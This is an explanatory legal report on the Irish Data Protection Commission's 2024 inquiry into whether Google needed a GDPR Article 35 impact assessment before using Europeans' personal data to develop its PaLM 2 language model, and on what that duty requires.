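# The Irish Data Protection Commission's inquiry into Google's PaLM 2 and the duty to assess privacy risks

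## What the Irish regulator opened, and why

On 12 September 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024), or DPC, announced a formal inquiry into Google Ireland Limited over PaLM 2, a large language model that Google had unveiled the year before. Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text, which tends to contain information about real people. EU law regulates what companies may do with such information, and in some cases it requires them to study the risks to people beforehand, in a data protection impact assessment. The inquiry concerns whether Google had to carry out such an assessment before it used Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2 and, if so, whether it did.

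The DPC's inquiry concerns whether Google complied with "any obligations that it may have had" to undertake an assessment under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation. Article 35 requires an assessment only where a use of personal data is likely to result in a high risk to people, so Google could argue that it had no such duty. It could also argue that it had the duty and did the assessment in time. The DPC is asking about an assessment "prior to engaging in the processing", so a document Google wrote after developing the model would be too late. The DPC would have to reject both arguments before it could find a breach, and it decided neither point by opening the inquiry.

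The DPC opened the inquiry under section 110 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which supplements the EU regulation. Section 110 lets the DPC open an inquiry in response to a complaint or on its own initiative, which is called an own-volition inquiry. The announcement did not say which kind this was.

*Yet another Big Tech company faces a regulatory crackdown over AI privacy* (Meyer, 2024) reports that a Google spokesperson said the company took its obligations seriously and would "work constructively with the DPC to answer their questions". The spokesperson did not say whether an assessment of PaLM 2 existed, or whether Google thought it had needed one.

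### The law, and why an Irish regulator leads

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, has applied since May 2018 and is the EU's main law on the use of personal data. Its basic terms are broad. The glossary of the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defines personal data as any information about a living person who is identified or identifiable. The information need not be secret, so a public post under someone's real name counts. Processing means doing something with the data, and the glossary's examples include collecting, storing, altering, sharing and destroying it. A company that builds a language model may therefore process personal data several times before the public starts using the model, as it collects text, filters it, stores it and trains on it. The main legal duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides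 why and how the processing happens.

The Irish regulator is handling the case because Google has its European headquarters in Dublin. When data processing is cross-border, the regulator in the country of the company's main establishment acts as lead supervisory authority and runs the case in cooperation with its counterparts elsewhere. Processing counts as cross-border if a company carries it out through establishments in several member states, or if it has only one establishment but the processing substantially affects people in more than one country. The national regulators sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which settles disputes between them. The PaLM 2 inquiry covers people in the whole European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

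Many of the largest technology companies have also chosen Ireland as their European base, so a fairly small office does a great deal of Europe's privacy enforcement. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) had 251 staff in December 2024 and 89 statutory inquiries on hand at the end of that month, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Most of its contact with companies never becomes an inquiry. Under what the DPC calls supervision, companies voluntarily bring it their plans before launch, and it comments, asks questions and recommends changes. It can move to enforcement if it sees a likely infringement. Before September 2024, the DPC's published dealings with Google over generative AI were supervisory.

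### What PaLM 2 was

Google presented PaLM 2 (Pathways Language Model 2) in May 2023 at I/O, its annual developer event, and said the model was powering more than 25 upcoming products and features, according to Silicon Republic's *DPC probes Google's AI model over personal data collection*. Decision Marketing's *Google faces GDPR probe over PaLM2 AI programme* reported that one use was summarising emails. The model could also write code, including in Verilog, a language engineers use to describe circuits when designing chips (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

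The best-known product was Bard, Google's chatbot to compete with ChatGPT. Bard first ran on a lightweight version of an older Google model, LaMDA, and moved to PaLM 2 in May 2023. Google soon replaced PaLM 2 with a newer family of models called Gemini, and gave the chatbot the same name.

The model was already out of date when the DPC announced its inquiry. Meyer called the inquiry "relatively beige" for that reason, and added that it was unclear what, if anything, Google might have to stop doing. That is a fair point about the practical stakes. It applies less to the legal question, which concerns what Google did before it processed the data, because retiring the model afterwards does not change the answer.

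### Bard's delayed arrival in the EU

The DPC has been interested in Google's assessments since at least the summer of 2023. Bard had been available in the United States and Britain since March. According to the DPC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), Google told the regulator in late May that it would release Bard in the EU by mid-June.

Politico reported on 13 June that the launch had been delayed. The next day, Silicon Republic carried a statement from Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner at the DPC, who said that the DPC had not had "any detailed briefing nor sight of a data protection impact assessment" and had asked for the information urgently. Google may well have had an assessment that it had not yet sent to the DPC. A Google spokesperson told Politico only that the company wanted to bring Bard to the EU responsibly and had been talking with privacy regulators.

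Doyle's statement was about the chatbot, but the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, the ICO (2023), also asked about the model underneath it. On 15 June it wrote to Google requesting copies of any impact assessments for Bard or PaLM 2. It also requested a list of the sources of personal data used to train PaLM 2, covering Google's own services, publicly accessible sources and third parties. The ICO set a deadline of 6 July and warned that it might otherwise consider a formal information notice, which it is an offence to ignore. Britain has its own version of the GDPR and the ICO has no part in the Irish case, but its first request is close to the question that the DPC opened an inquiry into fifteen months later.

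Google's answer is not public. The ICO (2024) released the letter in July 2024 in response to a freedom of information request, but withheld all its later correspondence with Google on the matter. It cited a statutory bar on disclosing what companies tell it during its work.

Google sent the DPC documents on Bard, but the DPC found them inadequate and told Google it had observations about the extent of the assessments and about missing information. Google held back the release while it acted on the first round of feedback. It added notices inside the product, updated Bard's privacy notice, made a warning more prominent and wrote more explanatory material for users. Bard opened in the EU on 13 July 2023. That day, Doyle told The Irish Times that Google had agreed to carry out a review and report to the DPC after three months of operation (*Google launches Bard chatbot in Europe*, 2023). Google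 also promised further reviews of its risk assessments.

CPO Magazine wrote that Google had "reportedly" given regulators an impact assessment, which the public cannot see. Even if that is right, an assessment of Bard from the summer of 2023 would not on its own show that Google had weighed the risks of PaLM 2 before training began, though it might discuss the training data. The 2023 dispute was over the launch of the Bard chatbot, and the changes that followed mostly concerned what Google told its users. The 2024 inquiry concerns the earlier development of PaLM 2, which Google had announced two months before Bard reached the EU.

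In its annual report for 2023, the DPC said it was still working through "voluminous and evolving documentation" on Bard. The PaLM 2 inquiry may have grown out of that work, though the DPC did not say so when it announced the inquiry.

### Meta and X

In the summer of 2024 the DPC intervened twice more over AI training, each time more forcefully. The first company was Meta, which planned to train a language model on public content that adults had shared on Facebook and Instagram. The privacy group noyb filed complaints objecting to Meta's reliance on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that lets a company use personal data without consent if it needs the data for a genuine interest of its own and people's rights do not outweigh that interest. Meta paused the plan in June. Meyer wrote that Meta "was ordered" to stop, but the DPC says the company paused after engagement with the regulator.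 Kelly and O'Shea also note in a legal commentary that the DPC did not have to use its urgent court powers.

X, formerly Twitter, was using the public posts of its European users to train its chatbot, Grok. After extensive engagement with the company, the DPC applied to the Irish High Court in early August for an order prohibiting the practice. It relied on section 134 of the Data Protection Act, which covers cases where the regulator sees an urgent need to protect people's rights, and which it had never used before. The judge agreed that the matter was urgent. X then gave the court undertakings to suspend its use of a specified body of personal data to train Grok. On 4 September, after X agreed to keep to those undertakings permanently, the court struck out the case without ruling on whether X had broken the GDPR.

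Eight days later the DPC announced the Google inquiry, which it described as part of its wider work with other European regulators on personal data in the development of AI. Meta and X had each agreed to stop doing something, but Google faced a formal investigation into something it had already done.

That wider work took place amid disagreement about the law. The DPC had put questions about AI models to the EDPB, and Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024* links this to a lack of consensus on fundamental points. The EDPB answered with a formal opinion in December 2024.

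Both of the other cases moved forward in 2025. Meta revised its plan, and the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* lists the changes, which include an in-app objection form, stronger filtering and de-identification of the data, and updated risk documents, including an impact assessment. The DPC required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working, and said that it would keep monitoring. This does not mean that the DPC certified Meta's plan as compliant. The DPC says that, in its supervision generally, it does not give "carte blanche or advance approval of plans to any organisation".

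The DPC opened a full inquiry into X in April 2025, and it addresses training itself more directly than the Google inquiry does. According to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, the DPC is examining X's use of publicly accessible posts for training on three grounds. The first is lawfulness, meaning whether X had a valid legal basis. The second is purpose limitation, which bars a company from collecting data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. This rule is hard to satisfy when a company trains on years of old posts. The third is transparency, meaning whether X told people what it was doing.

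As announced, the PaLM 2 inquiry covers only the assessment, not these questions. Whether Google wins or loses, the inquiry would therefore not settle whether the training itself was lawful. Even if Google won, for instance because no duty to assess arose, the training might still have breached some other part of the GDPR.

The DPC did not explain in its announcement why the inquiry was so narrow. Its annual report for 2024 attributed the Google case and two other new inquiries, into the Irish health service and Ryanair, to a mix of its own concerns and complaints from others, without saying which applied to Google. A narrow start does not necessarily prevent the DPC from examining other issues later. In a separate dispute over Google's online advertising auctions, a complainant, Johnny Ryan, tried to make the DPC investigate an additional issue that its own-volition inquiry into the same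 systems did not cover. The Irish Court of Appeal ruled against him in June 2024, holding that the DPC was entitled to finish its own inquiry first and then decide what to do about the rest.

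## What an impact assessment is and when the law requires one

In a data protection impact assessment, a company or public body sets out what it plans to do with personal data, how this could harm the people concerned, and how it will reduce those risks. These assessments are fairly routine. The supermarkets and convenience stores that the Data Protection Commission (DPC) reviewed in 2025 had completed 215 in three years, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The DPC also tells schools to do one before they install CCTV.

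Article 35(1) of the GDPR, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires the controller to carry out an impact assessment when the planned processing is likely to create a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms". The controller has to consider the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the article mentions new technologies in particular.

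The fullest official guidance is the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017). The Working Party brought together the EU's national regulators until the EDPB replaced it and adopted its guidance. The guidelines define a risk as an event and its consequences, and the controller estimates how severe and how likely the risk is. The rights at stake are mainly privacy and data protection, but can include free speech and protection from discrimination.

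The test concerns what was likely before the processing began, so the DPC would not need to show that PaLM 2 had harmed anyone. A harm that nobody could have foreseen would also not prove that Google had a duty to assess.

### When the risk counts as high

Article 35(3) gives three examples of processing that requires an assessment:

- a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them;
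- large-scale processing of criminal records or of "special categories" of data, such as health, religion and political opinions;
- systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area on a large scale.

The Working Party's examples of a publicly accessible area are all physical places, such as a street or a train station, so collecting text from the open web is not an obvious fit. But the list in Article 35(3) is not exhaustive. For everything outside it, the Working Party offers nine criteria:

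1. evaluating or scoring people, including profiling and prediction;
2. making automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
3. systematic monitoring;
4. using sensitive or highly personal data, which can include emails, diaries and location data as well as the special categories;
5. processing on a large scale;
6. matching or combining datasets in a way that people would not reasonably expect;
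7. using data about vulnerable people, such as children, patients or employees;
8. using new technology, or using technology in an innovative way;
9. processing that in itself prevents people from exercising a right or using a service or contract.

The Working Party says a controller can usually assume that processing needs an assessment if it meets two of these criteria, and sometimes if it meets only one. The Working Party thinks an online magazine that emails a generic daily digest to its subscribers probably needs no assessment, even though it may be processing data on a large scale. A company that gathers public social media data to build profiles probably needs one, because it may meet four of the criteria.

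Some of the criteria are vague. The GDPR does not define "large scale", but the Working Party suggests considering the number of people, the volume and range of data, and the duration and geographical extent of the processing. The Working Party also says that the public availability of data may be a factor if people could expect the further use, but it does not exempt public data.

Under the Working Party's guidelines, a company also has little room to argue that it needs no assessment because its safeguards keep the risk low. The Working Party says that processing which meets more of the criteria is more likely to need an assessment "regardless of the measures which the controller envisages to adopt". On this view, a company should cover filters and other protections in the assessment, not use them as a reason to skip it. The guidelines are not binding law, however, and a court could read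 Article 35 differently.

The Data Protection Commission's *Data Protection Impact Assessments*, a guide for organisations, is a little stricter. It says that processing which meets at least two criteria "will require" an assessment, and it lists ten criteria because it includes transfers of data outside the EU. It still lets a controller conclude that such processing is not high risk if the controller thoroughly documents its reasons. The Working Party adds that this record should include the views of the data protection officer, the person an organisation appoints to advise it on privacy law. If Google decided that PaLM 2 needed no assessment, the regulators would expect it to have such a record.

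### The DPC's own list

Article 35(4) requires each national regulator to publish a list of the kinds of processing that always need an assessment. The DPC sent a draft list to the EDPB in July 2018, and the EDPB found it too broad in some areas. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Publishes Finalised List of When a DPIA is Required* sets out the ten entries in the final version of November 2018.

Half of the entries concern profiling and tracking: profiling people on a large scale, profiling children and other vulnerable people to market to them, systematically tracking people's location or behaviour, linking datasets to analyse behaviour, and using profiling, algorithms or special category data to help decide who gets access to a service. Two more cover biometric data and genetic data, each only when another of the Working Party's criteria also applies. Another covers large-scale processing for which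 Ireland's Data Protection Act requires "suitable and specific measures" to protect people.

The remaining two are the most relevant to AI developers. One is using personal data on a large scale for a purpose other than the one for which the controller first collected it. The other is obtaining personal data from a source other than the person concerned without meeting the GDPR's transparency requirements. It applies even when the controller relies on an exemption because informing everyone would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

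None of the ten entries mentions training AI models, so the DPC would have to place PaLM 2 under a more general entry or rely on Article 35(1) itself. It can do either, because processing that is not on the list may still require an assessment.

A single assessment can cover a set of similar operations with similar risks. In the Working Party's example, a railway operator can cover the cameras in all its stations with one assessment. A developer could likewise argue that its assessment of an earlier model also covered the next one. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on how similar the two models were in their data, purpose and risks.

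### What an assessment must contain

Article 35(7) sets a minimum of four elements:

- a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes, including any legitimate interest that the controller relies on;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
- the measures that the controller plans to take against those risks and to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR.

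The controller can choose the format of the assessment. It must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and where appropriate it must seek the views of the people affected or their representatives. The Working Party accepts that a controller may skip consulting them if, for example, doing so would expose confidential business plans, but the controller should record why. The controller does not have to publish the assessment but must give it to the regulator on request, so the DPC may have documents on PaLM 2 that nobody outside the case has seen.

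If the assessment shows a high risk that the controller cannot reduce, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before starting the processing. The article refers to processing that would be high risk "in the absence of" mitigating measures, which could describe almost everything that needs an assessment. The Data Protection Commission's *Prior Consultation* adopts a narrower interpretation, under which the duty applies only when a high risk remains after safeguards. Most assessments therefore never need to go to the DPC, and the lack of an Article 36 consultation would not by itself show that a company had failed to carry out an assessment.

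### Before the processing, and again when risks change

The controller must carry out the assessment "prior to the processing". The Working Party advises starting as early as practicable in the design, even if some details are still unknown. The Data Protection Commission's guide says an assessment may not be possible at the very start, since a project needs goals and some outline before anyone can judge its risks. But both say that the need to update an assessment later does not justify delaying it.

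Collecting and storing text already count as processing, so a language model developer that waits until training begins to assess the risks may be too late for those steps. An assessment at that point could still improve the training, but it could no longer influence which data the developer collected.

After an assessment, Article 35(11), as reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, requires the controller to review where necessary whether its processing still matches the assessment, at least when the risk changes. A new technology or purpose could change the risk. The DPC's guide repeats a recommendation to reassess after three years, or sooner if circumstances change quickly.

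### Documents that look similar

AI developers write several other documents about risk, and none of them automatically satisfies Article 35.

The document closest to an impact assessment is the legitimate interests assessment. According to the Data Protection Commission (DPC)'s glossary, it tests whether a controller can rely on legitimate interests, the legal basis that noyb disputed in Meta's case. A company can pass that test and still need an impact assessment, which has to cover the wider risks and the measures against them. IAPP's *Key takeaways from Ireland's DPC annual report* reports that X gave the DPC both documents for Grok. The two overlap somewhat, and it would be hard to call a document with all four elements of Article 35(7) inadequate only because it had another title.

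The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires a separate fundamental rights impact assessment from certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as public bodies and banks that check creditworthiness. Developing a general-purpose model does not by itself trigger this duty, and the Act came too late to apply to PaLM 2.

Developers also test their models for dangerous or biased answers, and often publish a model card, a short document on what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Both deal mainly with the finished model and its users, while an impact assessment also has to consider the people whose information is in the training data, many of whom may never use the product. Tests of a finished model also come too late for an assessment made before training, though their results could still be useful in an assessment of the model's release.

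### How the DPC has applied the duty

The Working Party distinguishes between failing to do a required assessment and doing one incorrectly, and a regulator can fine a controller for either. The DPC has found both kinds of infringement.

In September 2022 the DPC fined Meta €405 million over its handling of teenagers' data on Instagram. Some teenagers had business accounts that displayed their phone numbers or email addresses, and teenagers' accounts were public by default. The DPC found several infringements, including one of Article 35(1), which sets out the basic duty to assess. The fine covered all of them, so the total is a poor guide to the fine for a missing assessment alone.

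Ireland's Department of Social Protection carried out an impact assessment, but it was incomplete. The department created biometric facial templates of people who applied for or renewed a Public Services Card. According to the Data Protection Commission's annual report, the DPC found in June 2025 that the assessment lacked details required by Article 35(7)(b) and (c), under which a controller must assess whether its processing is necessary and proportionate and what risks it poses to people. The DPC also found that the department had no valid legal basis for the biometric processing and had kept the templates unlawfully. It fined the department a total of €550,000 for these infringements and ordered it to stop the processing within nine months unless it could identify a valid legal basis. The department has appealed.

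These decisions suggest that Google could not end the inquiry just by producing a document called an impact assessment, since the DPC is willing to examine what an assessment contains. They are less helpful on whether PaLM 2 needed an assessment, because a large collection of mixed text is harder to classify as risky than children's contact details or facial biometrics.

### Reviews before launch

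The DPC also reads impact assessments outside formal inquiries. In February 2025 OpenAI told it about plans for ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks for a user, such as comparing flight prices or booking a restaurant table. The DPC reviewed OpenAI's assessment and asked for a technical demonstration of the back end to see the safeguards working. It then recommended clearer information for users. OpenAI revised a help page on safety and privacy, linked to it from the introductory screens, and added a warning to monitor the agent. The tool launched in the EU in July 2025.

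This process went more smoothly than Bard's in 2023, when the DPC complained shortly before the planned launch that it had not seen an assessment. But a review before launch may still come after data processing has begun. The changes the DPC lists all concern what OpenAI told users about the finished product, and the DPC did not report whether the assessment also covered the data used to train the underlying model.

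The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, said that several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through agents or similar tools, but dropped their plans after the regulator intervened. The DPC did not name the companies or mention impact assessments. However, such a plan would be a strong case for a review under Article 35(11), because it would turn messages that an agent read to complete a task into training data, including messages from people who did not know that an agent was involved.

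When the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced its report on AI supervision in September 2026, it said that it had dealt with companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, and had assessed thousands of pages of documents, including risk assessments. Google is among the companies it named, but we can't tell from that whether the documents included an assessment of PaLM 2.

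The DPC's most common complaint was about transparency, which came up in 72% of its supervision decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). It told companies that openness after processing would not excuse a failure to inform people beforehand. This duty is separate from the one in Article 35, but the DPC is equally strict about timing for both.

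### Proposed changes to Article 35

The rules on assessments may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, EU-wide lists of processing that does or does not need an assessment would replace the national lists, and there would be a common template and method for assessments. The high-risk test in Article 35(1) would stay.

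The EDPB has meanwhile adopted its own template, which was open for consultation until 9 June 2026. Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*, written during the consultation, says that using the template is voluntary but that the Omnibus, which was not yet final, could make a standard template compulsory.

None of this is likely to decide the PaLM 2 case. New EU rules do not normally govern conduct that was over before they took effect, and Google announced the model two and a half years before the European Commission made its proposal. Google might have an argument if a future EU list exempted the training of language models, because EU law sometimes gives a defendant the benefit of a later, more lenient rule on penalties. Google could try to extend that principle to a GDPR fine. The EU has not adopted such a list, so this argument is speculative for now.

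## Whether the duty applied to the development of PaLM 2

For the DPC to find that Google Ireland breached Article 35, four things would have to be true:

1. Developing PaLM 2 involved processing the personal data of people in the EU.
2. Google Ireland was a controller for that processing.
3. The processing was likely to result in a high risk to people.
4. Google did not carry out an adequate assessment before the processing began.

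Neither side has published its case, and Google's October 2024 submissions to the DPC are not public. The arguments below are therefore a reconstruction of what each side could argue, and their real arguments may differ. Google needs to win on only one of the four points.

### Personal data in the training text

Some of the best public evidence about Google's training data comes from a French competition case. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Related rights*, Google trained Bard's foundation model (a general model that developers can adapt to many uses) on content from press agencies and publishers without telling them. The authority fined Google €250 million for this and other breaches of its commitments to the press, and Google agreed not to contest the facts. MediaLaws' *Google vs publishers* adds that Google itself said it had trained the model on data from news sites, though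 it gave no dates.

News articles name many people, and many of those named in the French press live in the EU. Neither account names PaLM 2. But the French authority was looking at the version of Bard that Google launched in July 2023, two months after the chatbot moved to PaLM 2, so it probably meant PaLM 2.

Google's current *Privacy Policy* also says that the company may collect publicly available information online to help train its AI models. This is weaker evidence, because the policy may have been different when Google was developing PaLM 2.

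A recent copyright case shows how hard it is for outsiders to prove more than this. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google Ireland and alleged, among other things, that Google had trained Gemini's models on its articles. In November 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), written by an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, found nothing to support that allegation. The DPC has an easier task because it needs to show only that the data included information about some people in the EU, not any particular article, and it can require Google to hand over documents.

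Google could object that a language model is not a database. According to the Courthouse News reporter Hong, a lawyer for Google told the court in the Like Company case that the model "constructs text probabilistically" from learned patterns. The lawyer accepted that memorisation of text could not be completely ruled out in such systems, but said there was no evidence that this one had reproduced specific articles.

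On 4 September 2024, eight days before it announced the Google inquiry, the DPC asked the EDPB, among other questions, whether a finished model contains personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that it depends on the model. Training can leave personal data "absorbed" in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A regulator should treat a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could, by any means reasonably likely to be used, extract personal data about the people in the training set or obtain it by querying the model.

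Even if Google proved that nobody can get personal data out of PaLM 2, it could still have needed an assessment before building the model. The EDPB separates a model's deployment from its development, which includes collecting and preparing the training data and training on it. It says that the duty to document processing, including under Article 35 where a high risk is likely, covers training "even if the objective of the processing is anonymisation". In copyright law, Szpunar similarly separates the trained model from the stages leading up to it, and takes the view that training involves reproducing the works used.

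Google could also argue that it filtered personal information out of the text. A filter can greatly reduce the risk, but a company that filters text after collecting it has already processed whatever the filter removes. The company could avoid this only by not collecting from certain sources, and it would have to exclude nearly all text about identifiable people. Showing that it trained the model on servers in the United States would not help Google much, because the GDPR covers processing in the context of an EU establishment's activities wherever it takes place. The DPC would still have to connect the processing to Google Ireland.

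### Which Google company was responsible

The DPC is investigating Google Ireland, but Google LLC, the American company, may have made the main decisions about PaLM 2. Article 35 puts the duty to assess privacy risks on the controller. If Google LLC alone decided why and how to process the training data, Google Ireland could argue that it had no such duty.

Under Google's privacy policy, Google Ireland is the controller for users of Google's services in the European Economic Area, unless a notice for a particular service says otherwise. But Google LLC is the controller for information "indexed and displayed" in services like Google Search and Google Maps, wherever the person concerned lives.

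Neither rule clearly covers web text that Google uses to train a model. Someone named in a news article may never have used a Google service, so the rule for users may not apply, and training a model on the article is different from indexing or displaying it, as Search does. Google could argue that web training data is closer to Search, especially if Google gathered it with the same tools, and that Google LLC is therefore responsible for it.

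The question of responsibility would be much simpler for data from people's accounts. The policy lets Google use information from existing services to develop new ones, and the content Google collects includes emails and YouTube comments. If any such data from European users went into PaLM 2, Google Ireland would find it hard to deny responsibility, since Google names it as the controller for those users. The ICO asked Google about this in June 2023, but the answer is not public.

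In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) held Google Ireland responsible for account data in another case, fining it €403 million over its processing of location data. The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026) reports that the DPC made eight findings of infringement and that Google is challenging the fine. Even if the decision survives, it is of limited help with text that other people published on the web, because it concerns information from people using Google's services. The French fine on Alphabet, Google LLC, Google Ireland and Google France together does not settle the matter either, because competition law can hold several companies in a group liable for the same conduct without establishing which of them was the controller.

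Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever actually makes the decisions, so a privacy policy is only evidence of who that is. Google Ireland took on the role for European users in January 2019. Rooney (2018), writing for Google in *Some changes to our service model in Europe*, said this would not alter how its products worked or how it collected and processed user data. That may suggest the real decisions stayed in California, but two companies can be joint controllers, and the EDPB says that different stages of developing a model may have different controllers or joint ones. The DPC might not need to show that Google Ireland designed PaLM 2 if it could show that the company helped decide how to use Europeans' data in it.

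Google also has a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument. Rooney explained that the 2019 change was meant to let Google deal with EU regulators through the GDPR's "One Stop Shop", the system of lead authorities. If Google now insisted that an American company alone made the decisions about PaLM 2, it would weaken its claim to a single lead regulator for that processing, and other national regulators might try to act on their own.

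The public evidence supports the DPC less on this point than on the other three. Internal records, such as agreements between the Google companies or minutes showing who approved the data, could easily change that.

### Whether a high risk was likely

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, has taken the clearest position on models like PaLM 2. Its *Carrying out an data protection impact assessment if necessary* (June 2024) said that developing a foundation model or a general-purpose AI system requires an assessment whenever it involves personal data. The CNIL reasons that in most cases nobody can list all the future uses of such a system in advance, and some of them could harm the people in the training data. This fits PaLM 2 well, since Google used it for a chatbot, for summarising emails and for writing code. If the DPC agrees with the CNIL, it will have little left to prove on this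 point once it shows that the training data included personal data.

Google could reply that this guidance came from a regulator that is not leading the case, more than a year after Google announced PaLM 2. The DPC told the EDPB in September 2024 that the national regulators had no harmonised position on AI models. The EDPB's opinion does not settle the point either. It describes impact assessments as important where a high risk is likely, but expressly leaves them out of its analysis. Its discussion of risk mostly concerns a different question, whether a developer can rely on legitimate interests.

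It would therefore be safer for the DPC to rely on the nine criteria from 2017 and its own list from 2018, both of which Google could have consulted before it built PaLM 2. The later guidance still helps show how regulators apply them to AI.

Scale is the easiest criterion. The CNIL counts processing as large-scale if it involves a very large number of people, so training on a great deal of data is not enough by itself. A developer could train a model on an enormous archive of weather readings without meeting the criterion, but a general language model trained on news sites and other web pages would almost certainly meet it. The EDPB says that web scraping, the automated collection of information from public websites, can significantly affect individuals without enough safeguards, because it is indiscriminate and collects so much data about so many people.

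PaLM 2 probably also counts as new technology. The CNIL judges novelty by the general state of technical knowledge, so PaLM 2 could qualify even if it was routine for Google, which had built language models before. The CNIL excludes AI techniques that have been tested in real conditions for several years, but includes newer ones, such as deep learning, whose risks are still poorly understood. Large language models are a form of deep learning. Google's strongest answer is that deep learning was no longer new by 2023. However, its use in chatbots for the general public was still new.

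Meeting these two criteria would normally be enough to require an assessment, unless Google had documented why the risk was not high. It is less certain that the development of PaLM 2 met the other criteria, because they depend more on what was in the data.

The CNIL lists combining datasets among the criteria particularly relevant to AI development, and a developer that puts news articles, forum posts and books into one training set is combining sources. But the Working Party was concerned with combinations that people would not reasonably expect, typically those in which a company links records about the same person. Pooling text does not necessarily link such records. The criterion would fit better if Google had added data from its own services to data from the web.

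Text from the open web will also include some information about children. It would be odd if a few school sports reports were enough to meet the criterion on vulnerable people, since almost any large collection of text would then qualify. The case for meeting it would be stronger if Google had used sources where children write a lot, or had made no attempt to exclude them.

The EDPB's opinion cites a 2023 Court of Justice judgment against Meta that makes it difficult to argue that a few mentions of people's health or religion do not matter in a very large dataset. The court ruled that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the sensitive items from the rest at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the GDPR's ban on processing such data, unless an exception applies. The judgment is about that ban, not Article 35, so it does not show that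 training on mixed text is always high risk.

Many people whose data was used in training would not have known about it. This is relevant to what they could reasonably expect, though it is not one of the nine criteria. The EDPB says regulators should consider whether people are aware that their data is online, and that mentioning AI development in a privacy policy does not necessarily mean people can expect it. It adds that large-scale scraping could make people feel watched and censor themselves.

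People's lack of awareness also matters because the DPC's own list includes obtaining data indirectly without meeting the GDPR's transparency requirements, even when an exemption applies. A company that scrapes the web can hardly contact everyone whose name it finds, so this entry may be the DPC's most direct way to show that the duty applied. Google would have to prove that it met the requirements in some other way, such as through public notices. If Google instead reused data it had collected for Search or another service, the entry on large-scale use for a new purpose could apply.

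Google's best objection is probably that the criteria are only a guide to whether a high risk was likely. It could say that the text was mostly public already, that the model was not meant to profile anyone, and that filters removed the most dangerous details. Even the CNIL accepts that a controller may skip the assessment when several criteria apply, if it can establish "with sufficient certainty" that the processing does not expose people to high risks.

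That standard is difficult for the developer of a general-purpose model to meet. The CNIL's list of risks includes leaks of the training data, attacks that extract personal data from the model, and invented claims about real people that could damage their reputations. Google would have needed to be confident about all of these risks before it had a finished model to test. It might honestly have become confident, but it could hardly have done so without an analysis much like an impact assessment. The evidence that a high risk was likely is therefore fairly strong, though no court has yet confirmed the CNIL's view of foundation models.

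### Whether an assessment came in time

This point is the most speculative, because nobody outside the case can say whether Google assessed PaLM 2's privacy risks. Google would be in a weak position if it had no records, since the GDPR requires controllers to be able to show that they comply. The EDPB says that when regulators examine a claim that a model is anonymous, they should ideally check for any impact assessment, any decision that one was unnecessary, and any advice from the data protection officer. The DPC could reasonably ask Google for the same documents.

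The harder cases are those in which Google had an assessment, but it covered the wrong thing or was done at the wrong time. There seems to be no published ruling on any of these situations for a language model.

Suppose first that Google assessed Bard but not PaLM 2, the model underneath it. The CNIL recommends one general assessment for development and deployment when the developer controls both and already knows how it will use the system. If the use is still unclear, the developer can assess only the development phase, and whoever deploys the system must consider separately whether deployment needs an assessment too. An assessment of Bard alone looks too narrow because Google also announced many other uses for PaLM 2, though Google might argue that one document could cover both because it always intended the model for Bard. A Bard assessment could still be enough if it had a proper section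 on the training data and Google wrote it before the processing began.

Google might have a better argument based on how the DPC works with companies. In its 2026 report on AI supervision, the DPC says it aims to influence products at the "pre-processing stage", but also to see that companies identify significant risks before they launch products in Europe. A company that dealt with the DPC mostly around launches might have come to treat the launch as the deadline. That could make a late assessment more understandable, but it would not change the deadline in Article 35.

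Both the EDPB and CNIL's *AI system development* treat creating the dataset as part of development. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) says its inquiry concerns processing "associated with the development" of PaLM 2, which seems broad enough to include collecting the data. On this reading, if Google wrote an assessment after collecting the data but before training the model, the assessment would have been on time for the training but late for the collection, and the DPC could find a breach for the collection alone.

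Google could answer that it had collected the text years before for other purposes, so the development of PaLM 2 began only when its engineers selected and copied what they needed. This is plausible because Google runs a search engine. This argument would help Google on timing, but it would also mean that Google had reused the data for a new purpose, which the DPC lists as a reason to require an assessment.

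An assessment at this stage could still have led Google to drop sources, remove personal details or replace names with invented ones before training. The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people have time to exercise their rights. The DPC might therefore consider a breach of this kind less serious than having no assessment.

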